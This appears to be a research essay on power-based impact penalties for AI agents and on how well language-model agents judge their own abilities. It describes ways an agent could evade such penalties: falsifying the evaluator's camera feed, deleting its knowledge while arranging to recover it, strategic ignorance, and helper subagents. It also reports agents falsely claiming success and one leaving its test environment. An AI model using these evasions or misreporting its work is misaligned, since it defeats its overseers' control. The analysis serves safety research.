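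In the original keypad example these choices are fixed, and the two targets give the power values below. An agent shut out of the corridor has a power of 0.2, so the penalty for walking up to the keypad, before multiplying by λ, is the entry minus 0.2.

| What the agent believes | Effective power, as the agent forecasts it | Effective power, as a well-informed evaluator measures it | Full-information power, by either calculation |
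|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the code | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every code has a 1% chance | 0.208 | 0.208 on average | 1 |
| A wrong code has a 90% chance | 0.92 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The right code has a 10% chance, every other code less | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |

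## Learning, ignorance and false beliefs under each penalty

An agent can change its beliefs by reading, asking questions, running tests or forgetting, and any of these can change its power or its estimate of its power. For example, an AI that has to invent a better solar cell would sensibly start by learning materials science from a textbook. One reader asked Turner whether the penalty would forbid this if knowledge is power.

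Turner answered that it depends on how much power the reading gains compared with other plans. The penalty doesn't forbid anything outright, so an agent will accept a small gain in power if it helps enough with the task. Turner's example of good behavior was an agent that reads a beginner's book on paperclips and then makes a few more paperclips.

If the textbook stays on the shelf, the penalty for reading it is even smaller under the comparison with waiting, because an agent that waits could still read it later. The penalty matters when the agent won't get another chance to learn.

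The outcome then depends on λ, the weight of the penalty. Turner proposed starting with a large λ and lowering it slowly until the agent does something reasonably helpful. This is safe if catastrophic plans raise measured power much more than helpful ones do, and Turner suggested a factor of ten. Under a penalty on believed power, learning can use up that margin. An agent that learns how to do something dangerous has made most of the gain in believed power before it acts, so it may get the same penalty whether or not it intends to use what it learned.

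### Krakovna's objection

Victoria Krakovna objected to Turner's 2020 version, which measures only how well the agent could do its own task. She imagined an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape, causing a pandemic. The pandemic doesn't change the AI's ability to design viruses, so the AI would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not for the pandemic.

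Turner thought that gaining power may be the main way a very capable system does great harm. Such a system might realize that breaking things gets it into trouble, and so be careful as long as people have power over it. Krakovna wasn't convinced, because an AI could set off a pandemic, an accidental nuclear war or extreme climate change without seeking power. An AI that doesn't foresee the escape also has no reason to guard against it.

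Switching to effective or full-information power wouldn't help, since the pandemic may raise neither. Penalizing losses of ability might help. The original penalty does this with random auxiliary goals, some of which could depend on other people being alive. Krakovna considered it essential that a penalty can prevent side effects this way. But a penalty based on the agent's own forecasts would still miss an escape that the agent didn't foresee.

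### The price of a note

Suppose a visitor offers the agent at the keypad a note, and the offer won't be repeated. The note contains the code for the door and a tip that would raise the agent's chance of finishing its task from 0.6 to 0.7, and the agent can't read one without the other. Finishing the task is worth 1. The agent knows that the note is accurate but has no other information about the code.

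Under a penalty on believed power, reading the note gains the agent 0.1 on its task and raises its believed power from 0.208 to 1. It reads the note only if

0.1 > λ × 0.792

which means that λ must be below about 0.126. At λ = 0.67, the penalty for reading would be 0.53, more than five times what the tip is worth.

More generally, when an offer won't be repeated, believed power rises by the value of the information averaged over the auxiliary goals. The agent therefore accepts the information when its value for the task is more than λ times that average. This rule favors information that is useful only for the task. If the visitor offered to black out the code, the agent would accept, and its designers would probably approve. It is harder to black out the parts of a materials science textbook that serve other goals, because much of what helps with solar cells helps with other things too.

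Under a penalty on full-information power, the agent reads the note whatever λ is. An agent that knew everything could already open the door, so measured power is 1 before and after reading. The agent can then open the door without being penalized. So the penalty gives an agent no reason to avoid learning codes, passwords or anything else that would turn possible power into usable power.

Under a penalty on effective power, the agent's own forecast gives the same result as believed power. The results differ if an evaluator who knows the code calculates the penalty after the agent has read the note. If the note shows a wrong code and the agent trusts it completely, its believed power rises to 1, as before. But its effective power falls from 0.208 on average to 0.2, because it no longer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of guessing the code.

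Now suppose the code is right but the agent takes the note for a joke and gives the code a probability of only 2%. That still makes it the likeliest code, so the agent would type it. Believed power rises by 0.008 and effective power by 0.792. The table gives the highest λ at which the agent reads each kind of note, if it has learned from experience what each kind costs and the penalty counts only gains:

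| What the note shows | Penalty on believed power | Penalty on effective power, set by an evaluator | Penalty on full-information power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right code, which the agent trusts | 0.126 | 0.126 | Any |
| A wrong code, which the agent trusts | 0.126 | Any | Any |
| The right code, which the agent doubts | 12.5 | 0.126 | Any |

A penalty on believed power therefore discourages useful learning and is small for an agent in doubt. The agent in the last row can open the door but receives almost no penalty. The evaluator's penalty is larger for that agent, but an agent that trusts wrong codes gets the tip without being penalized. If designers trained many agents with the evaluator's penalty, the ones that misread every code they saw would score best.

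The evaluator also has to keep the penalty secret until the agent has read the note. If the agent knew in advance that the penalty was zero for a wrong code and 0.792λ for a right one, it could use the penalty to work out which notes to trust.

Training can distort an agent's beliefs more directly. If the same training signal adjusts both the agent's choices and its world model, training can lower the penalty by making the model underestimate what the agent can do. The 2019 version of AUP avoids this because the agent learns its auxiliary Q-values only from the auxiliary rewards. The penalty can affect those estimates only by changing where the agent goes, and so what it learns.

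### Evidence that counts as impact

In the examples so far, the agent is penalized for gaining information that makes it more capable. Some formulas also penalize it for gaining information that doesn't. Nayebi's proposed penalty does this, because the change in expectations it measures includes what the agent learned from a person's reply.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that its off-switch works, and a person's reply reveals whether it does. The agent's probability rises to 1 nine times out of ten and falls to 0 otherwise, so the average absolute change is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, although nobody has touched the switch. An agent with this penalty has a reason not to find out whether its off-switch works, even though its designers would surely want it to know.

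Averaging the later expectations before taking the difference removes the problem, because the average is still 0.9. But averaging first can also hide a real effect, such as when the agent's action breaks the switch half the time and repairs it the other half.

### When free information has negative value

A 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good seems to show that refusing free information is irrational. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* sets out the argument that an agent can always ignore what it learns, so it can't expect to do worse by learning before it chooses.

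The first of the theorem's two relevant assumptions is that learning changes only the agent's beliefs, so every outcome is worth as much afterwards as before. A penalty on believed power breaks this assumption because it makes the agent's reward depend on what it believes. *Information Avoidance*, by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, reviews evidence that beliefs can matter to people directly, as when someone would rather not hear bad news, and notes that this can give them a reason to avoid useful, free information. A penalized agent can likewise have a reason to avoid learning that it is more capable than it thought, because that belief would lower its reward.

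The other assumption is that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth shows that an agent with any doubt about this can be rationally required to refuse free information, even if it never makes a mistake. In the keypad example with the alarm, a wrong code leaves the agent with 0 and walking away leaves it with 0.2. A stranger offers a card with a code that is right one time in ten. If the agent updates correctly, it values trying the code at 0.1 and walks away with 0.2. But if there is a probability *r* that it would trust the card too much and try the code, looking at the card is worth 0.2 − 0.1*r*. For any *r* above zero, this is less than the 0.2 it gets by walking away without looking, so the agent should refuse to look, even without a penalty on its power.

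Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false, and that the sound advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is useful only when it lets you do that. This also explains why the note doesn't change a penalty on full-information power. The measure already includes the plan "type the right code", in which the act depends on the answer, so the note adds nothing.

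### Strategic ignorance

People sometimes refuse information to control their own later behavior. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models a person who can consume a good that affects their future welfare. The person doesn't know how large the effect is but can find out for free. Their preferences are time-inconsistent, meaning that the choice they prefer in advance is no longer the one they prefer when the time comes.

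For example, a smoker looking a year ahead thinks smoking is worth it only if the risk of serious illness is below 10%. With a cigarette in front of her, she would accept any risk below 30%. She currently estimates the risk at 35%, so she doesn't smoke. A free test will tell her that her risk is either 20% or 50%, with equal probability. If it is 50%, she still won't smoke. If it is 20%, she will smoke, which is a mistake by her own long-term judgment, so she is better off without the test.

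Carrillo and Mariotti prove that a person who can't commit to future choices may stop learning for such reasons, and that every equilibrium in which this happens is better for all of the person's successive selves than learning everything. Brocas and Carrillo (2000) add that strategic ignorance should systematically bias the payoffs people perceive. Designers might find a similar bias when they measure the believed power of agents that choose when to stop learning.

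A power penalty doesn't by itself make an agent time-inconsistent, because the same formula applies at every step, but a planned change to the penalty can. Suppose designers will lower λ from 0.67 to 0.05 next week, when the visitor with the note is coming. At λ = 0.05 the agent will read the note, for a net gain of 0.06. If it judges next week's choices by this week's λ, reading the note is a net loss of 0.43, so it would rather not find out where the visitor will be.

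*Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) compares a "naive" agent, which assumes its preferences will stay the same, with a "sophisticated" one, which knows they may change. The sophisticated agent may choose to stay ignorant when it expects its future self to overreact to what it learns, a reason the naive agent doesn't have.

### Can an agent plan to be wrong?

The smoker chooses ignorance, but her estimate of 35% is accurate given what she knows. Planning to hold a false belief is harder. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow considers someone who wants evidence of being popular whether or not it is true. He argues that if you know how an inquiry is set up, you can't expect it to favor the answer you want. If you read only books by creationists, you already expect them to contain the strongest points against evolution. Those points should make you doubt evolution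 more only if they are better than you expected, and you can't count on that in advance.

Conservation of expected evidence also holds at the keypad when the agent consults a biased source. Suppose an agent is 50% sure of a code and wants to be less sure, to lower its believed power. It asks a guard who always says "wrong" about wrong codes and also says it about right ones 80% of the time. The guard says "wrong" 90% of the time, and the agent's confidence drops only to 0.4/0.9, or 44%. The other 10% of the time the guard says "right", and its confidence rises to 100%. The agent's expected confidence is still 0.9 × 0.444 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5.

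New information never lowers believed power on average, so a penalty on believed power gives a rational agent a reason to stay ignorant. But the agent can't expect to reduce the penalty by steering itself toward false beliefs, however carefully it picks its sources.

It has other ways, though, which Salow sets aside. People can exploit a known weakness, for instance by printing the case against a view in an ugly font. They can also use hypnosis, or exploit forgetting by asking a friend to tell them in a year that they are popular, knowing they won't remember having asked.

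An AI agent may be able to forget much more easily than a person, by deleting a file or starting a fresh session. Under a penalty that compares the agent with a world in which it never acted, an agent that has read the note incurs a penalty of 0.792λ at every step for as long as it knows the code. Deleting the code ends the penalty, which could be good if the agent kept only the tip. But if the agent won't be at the door until next month, it could ask a colleague to send it the code on the day, then delete the code and all record of the request. Its believed power would then be 0.208, but its effective power would be 1. An evaluator who had seen the request would know that the agent could still get the code, but the agent wouldn't.

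### Delusion boxes

Turner has described a more general trick, a "delusion box" that keeps the agent's attainable utility for every auxiliary goal constant while the agent gains power in other ways. Which targets it defeats depends on how it works.

The crudest kind falsifies the readings that go into the penalty. Suppose a separate program calculates the agent's believed power using a camera pointed at the door, and the agent tapes a photograph of a closed door over the lens. The program then outputs 0.2 whether the door is open or not. With λ = 0.67, the photograph lets the agent avoid a penalty of 0.536 when it opens the door, so it would give up almost that much task reward to put the photograph there. An evaluator who looked at the door directly would find that effective and full-information power had both risen, but one who relied on the same camera would be fooled.

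The problem is worse if the auxiliary goals are about what the agent sees, as they were in Turner's 2018 version. A device that controls everything the agent would see while pursuing those goals changes how well the agent can really do on them. The agent's attainable utilities then actually stay constant, and all three measures correctly show no change. The error is in the choice of goals, so better information about the world wouldn't fix it. Using goals about the state of the room would prevent this device from working, but not one that physically limits the agent whenever it pursues those goals.

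### Subagents

The agent can build a second agent, called a subagent, to do that limiting. Stuart Armstrong worked out how a subagent affects different penalties.

Suppose the door is closed and the agent's power is 0.2. It now has a helper that can open the door, with this program:

- If the agent does nothing, the helper works on the agent's task and uses the room however it likes.
- If the agent asks for help with an auxiliary goal, the helper does just enough to bring the agent's attainable utility for that goal to 0.2.

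The agent's power is still 0.2, so it incurs no penalty, however strong the helper becomes. If the two cooperated fully on any auxiliary goal, they could reach 1. The agent then does nothing while the helper does the task.

None of the three targets solves this by itself, because nobody is mistaken. The agent believes it can achieve 0.2, and it would achieve 0.2. Full-information power does a little better, since it would include any strange request that got past the helper's restrictions, but if the program has no flaws, full-information power is also 0.2.

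Armstrong showed that it matters whether the penalty is on losses or gains of power. An agent and its helper can together always do at least as well as the agent alone. So if a penalty on losses keeps the agent from becoming weaker than if it had never acted, the pair can't become weaker either. A penalty on gains doesn't limit the pair in this way, because the agent's own power can stay the same while the pair's rises. Armstrong remarked that the reverse would have been better for a low-impact agent. With the stepwise comparison, a helper can get around penalties in both directions.

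An evaluator can avoid the mistake by measuring what the agent and its helper could do together, which is 1 here. The evaluator must recognize the helper, which might be a script, a contract with a supplier or a person who has agreed to do a favor. Nayebi instead requires every agent that the first one creates to inherit its values, including the low-impact penalty. This covers copies and programs the agent launches through an action its designers control, but not the person doing a favor. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, once somebody has altered it, will ever break the rules. Checking its behavior over a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a helper could wait longer than that before it uses the room.

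## How well language-model agents judge their own abilities

In the keypad examples, the agent's beliefs were chosen to suit each case. Researchers can roughly measure a language model's beliefs about its abilities by asking it how likely it is to succeed at a task. The stated chance stands in for the model's believed power for that task, and its success rate when it tries stands in for its effective power. In most of the studies from 2025 and 2026, the stated chance is much too high.

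### Stated and measured success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked each model for the probability that it would solve each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks in one attempt. The model then attempted each task in a separate session. Every model they tested, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, overestimated its success rate.

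Most of the models still gave higher probabilities to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A calibrated model can rank tasks badly. For example, a model that always predicts its overall success rate is calibrated but scores 0.5.

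Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave agents 100 harder software tasks, which typically needed changes to several files. One agent wrote a fix, then a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, while its real success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's average estimate before any work had started was 99%.

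Opus's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% three quarters of the way through. The later figure was below its actual success rate. The drop did not predict failure, because its confidence fell slightly more on the attempts that succeeded.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open-weight models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but the real success rate was 31%. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65%. The final estimates distinguished successful attempts from failed ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but the halfway estimates did no better than 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents dropping one line of search for another, which happened more than eight times per attempt on one benchmark. Confidence in an abandoned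 search is not informative about the next one. Halfway estimates were better for work in a computer terminal (AUROC 0.66 to 0.78), where early actions leave lasting changes.

This is awkward for a power penalty, which needs an estimate at every step and not just at the end.

Newer agents still sometimes claim success when they have failed. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested agents that had to keep building on their own code. In 52% of the steps they failed, the agents reported that the step was complete and named no problem. The rate was 26% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 82% for Grok 4.7. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents wrote code to control a robot, they claimed success after 15% to 34% of failed attempts.

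Agents tend to make the opposite mistake about their speed, which they underestimate. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median actual time was 6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 13 for Fable 5.1. In an earlier study, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), forecasts were four to seven times too long.

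An agent that overestimates how long it will take to earn a reward underrates its power if it discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99 per minute, expecting a reward after 15 minutes instead of 6 lowers the reward's estimated value by about 9%. This error is small compared with the errors in stated success.

### The error at the keypad

Suppose the keypad's door opens if the agent submits a correct fix to one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks. The agent has written a fix and has one chance to submit it, and a wrong fix does no harm. If it doesn't submit, its power stays at 0.2. If the fix is correct with probability *p*, submitting raises its power to 0.2 + 0.8*p*.

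GPT-5.2-Codex estimates *p* at 0.73, so its believed power after submitting is 0.784. The measured rate of 0.35 gives an effective power of 0.48. At λ = 0.67, the penalty for submitting is 0.39 if based on believed power and 0.19 if based on effective power. Using believed power makes the penalty 0.20 too high, so the agent turns down any submission with a value between 0.19 and 0.39, which an accurate penalty would allow.

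| Model | Stated success | Measured success | Believed power | Effective power | Overcharge at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.784 | 0.480 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.816 | 0.376 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.688 | 0.416 | 0.18 |

The penalty is too large by λ × 0.8 × (stated − measured), so at this λ every 10 points of overconfidence adds about 0.05. If an agent underrates itself by 10 points, its penalty is about 0.05 too small, which is the more worrying error.

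Designers could correct the model's average error. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts GPT-5.2-Codex's stated probabilities into realistic ones, which reduced the typical gap between stated and measured rates from 42 points to 1. But the stated probabilities only weakly distinguished good fixes from bad ones (AUROC 0.58), so the corrected forecasts would be close to 35% for both, and the penalty would be about 0.19 either way. An evaluator who could test the fix would give a penalty of 0.54 for a correct one and zero for a broken one.

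Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the fix was correct, also reduced overconfidence. For Gemini and Opus, it lowered confidence more on failed fixes than on successful ones, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. For GPT, it lowered confidence equally on both.

### Experience and newer models

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. The model could decline any contract, and it saw the results of those it accepted. It could solve half of the tasks, so a model with perfect foresight would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

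GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 mostly became more cautious. It was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, but its stated probabilities fell only a little and it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. All the models still predicted a success rate above 50% at the end.

This resembles the keypad with the alarm, where an agent's choice depends on both its confidence and the stakes. A designer who tracked only Sonnet's stated probabilities would have missed most of the change in its behavior.

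Experience within a single task helped less. In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models for a new estimate after every action on about 500 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. On the short Python tasks, overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models but showed no trend in the GPT or Llama families. In preliminary tests, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and then score their own work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored themselves about 20 points too high, and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored itself too high. Claude Opus 5 usually scored itself more than 10 points too low.

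Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average and Opus 5 passed 97%, but both probably estimated their scores at about 85%. If so, the shift from overestimating to underestimating came from greater ability rather than greater modesty. A penalty based on such estimates would go from too large to too small as models improved.

One reason may be that models know more about language models in general than about themselves. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. After adjusting for overall success, the difference between two models' confidence on a question barely predicted which would do better. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result for behavior: the largest models predicted their own conduct no better than smaller models did, and their predictions fitted the smaller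 models about as well as themselves. A self-estimate based on general knowledge of language models would tend to miss any ability peculiar to one agent, such as knowing a particular code.

Training can narrow the gap. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, state its confidence *c* at each step of household tasks in a text game. The main reward for the forecast was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

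1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

which is highest when *c* = *p*, so the model does best by stating the true chance. The typical gap between stated and measured success fell from 42 points to below 12, and the model completed as many tasks as before. It mostly learned to recognize which tasks it would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was harder.

### Estimating control from outside

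Designers can estimate an agent's chance of success without relying on what it says about itself. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) makes this estimate from a bank of the agent's past attempts and their outcomes. On tasks in simulated apps, the method had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.72 for the models' stated confidence, and it improved as the bank grew. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) trained a simple model to judge success from features of an agent's whole record of actions, and this model beat the standard methods on eight benchmarks.

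Other agents' records also help predict an agent's success rate. In a test on three cybersecurity benchmarks in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models estimated one agent's success rate from the other agents' rates and descriptions of the agents. Their calibration errors were 1.6 to 4.1 points, while guessing the other agents' average missed by 12 to 20 points. Estimating an overall rate is easier than forecasting a single attempt, because errors on individual tasks cancel out. But the results show that an evaluator with good records may not need to ask the agent or test it.

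Unlike these methods, the empowerment estimate that Song and colleagues compute from transcripts doesn't need a definition of success. They applied it to four language models working on copies of real websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with higher estimated empowerment earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no such relationship on the shopping site, probably because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

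The estimate can also be too high when an agent gets varied results without having much control. In a simulated customer-service job for a retailer, the smallest model had the highest estimated empowerment because it kept inventing invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. All the models did very badly at that job. In a similar job for an airline, where they did better, estimated empowerment rose with model size, as expected.

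The model Qwen2.5-32B scored high on the Reddit tasks although it did them badly, because in 40% of its attempts it left the test copy of the site and went to outside websites such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat the score as inflated, since the agent failed its task. The result may still be more useful for a power penalty than for measuring skill, because designers who wanted to limit an agent's power would probably want to know that it had left the test environment.

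The experiment closest to the keypad example used a website where the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o, given a memory of its previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Average empowerment was 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones, although the estimator had been given no information that logging in mattered. The difference was clear for passwords but not for usernames, which makes sense because a username alone does not give access.

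True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure also shows that the estimates can be off by about 0.1 bits, more than a third of the value of a valid login. The estimator learned from transcripts in which agents had already logged in. Like an agent that learns from penalties in training, it needs examples of successful access before it can recognize the right credentials.

### From a forecast to a measure of power

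The definitions of power average over many goals, but each of these studies measures success at tasks that researchers set, mostly in software. An agent's errors in judging its ability to fix bugs might differ, in either direction, from its errors in judging its ability to obtain money or avoid shutdown. The results also depend on how hard the tasks are. A model that always estimates a 75% chance of success looks overconfident on tasks it solves a third of the time and underconfident on tasks it nearly always solves. Researchers prefer hard tasks because easy ones don't distinguish between models, so part of the overconfidence in these results may come from the choice of tasks.

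An agent's stated forecast may also differ from whatever guides its choices. Barkan and colleagues checked this with the contracts and found that models nearly always accepted when their stated probability was above some threshold and declined otherwise. That suggests the forecasts were sincere. But each model had to write its probability and then its decision in a single line, so the decision may have followed from the number it had just written.

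Other evidence points the opposite way. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites research in which models' stated confidence had little effect on whether they declined a question, even when the consequences of a wrong answer were bad enough that they should have. It also cites evidence that a model's internal confidence signals do affect that choice. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), a standard agent identified what was blocking 54 of 64 tasks but met the researchers' strict standard for responding to it in only 26. A penalty calculated from such an agent's statements could reflect those statements accurately and still mispredict what the agent will do.

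Language models don't compute the value functions in the penalty formulas. To imitate AUP, a designer would have to ask the model for two forecasts for each auxiliary goal, one assuming that the agent acts and one assuming that it waits. With 30 goals, as in the 2019 grid worlds, that is 60 forecasts per action, and the penalty depends on small differences within each pair. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that replacing "complete" with "finish" in a question about how long a task would take changed the answers by roughly 10%. If forecasts of success are as sensitive to wording, a rise in power from 0.50 to 0.52 would be smaller than the change caused by rewording the question.
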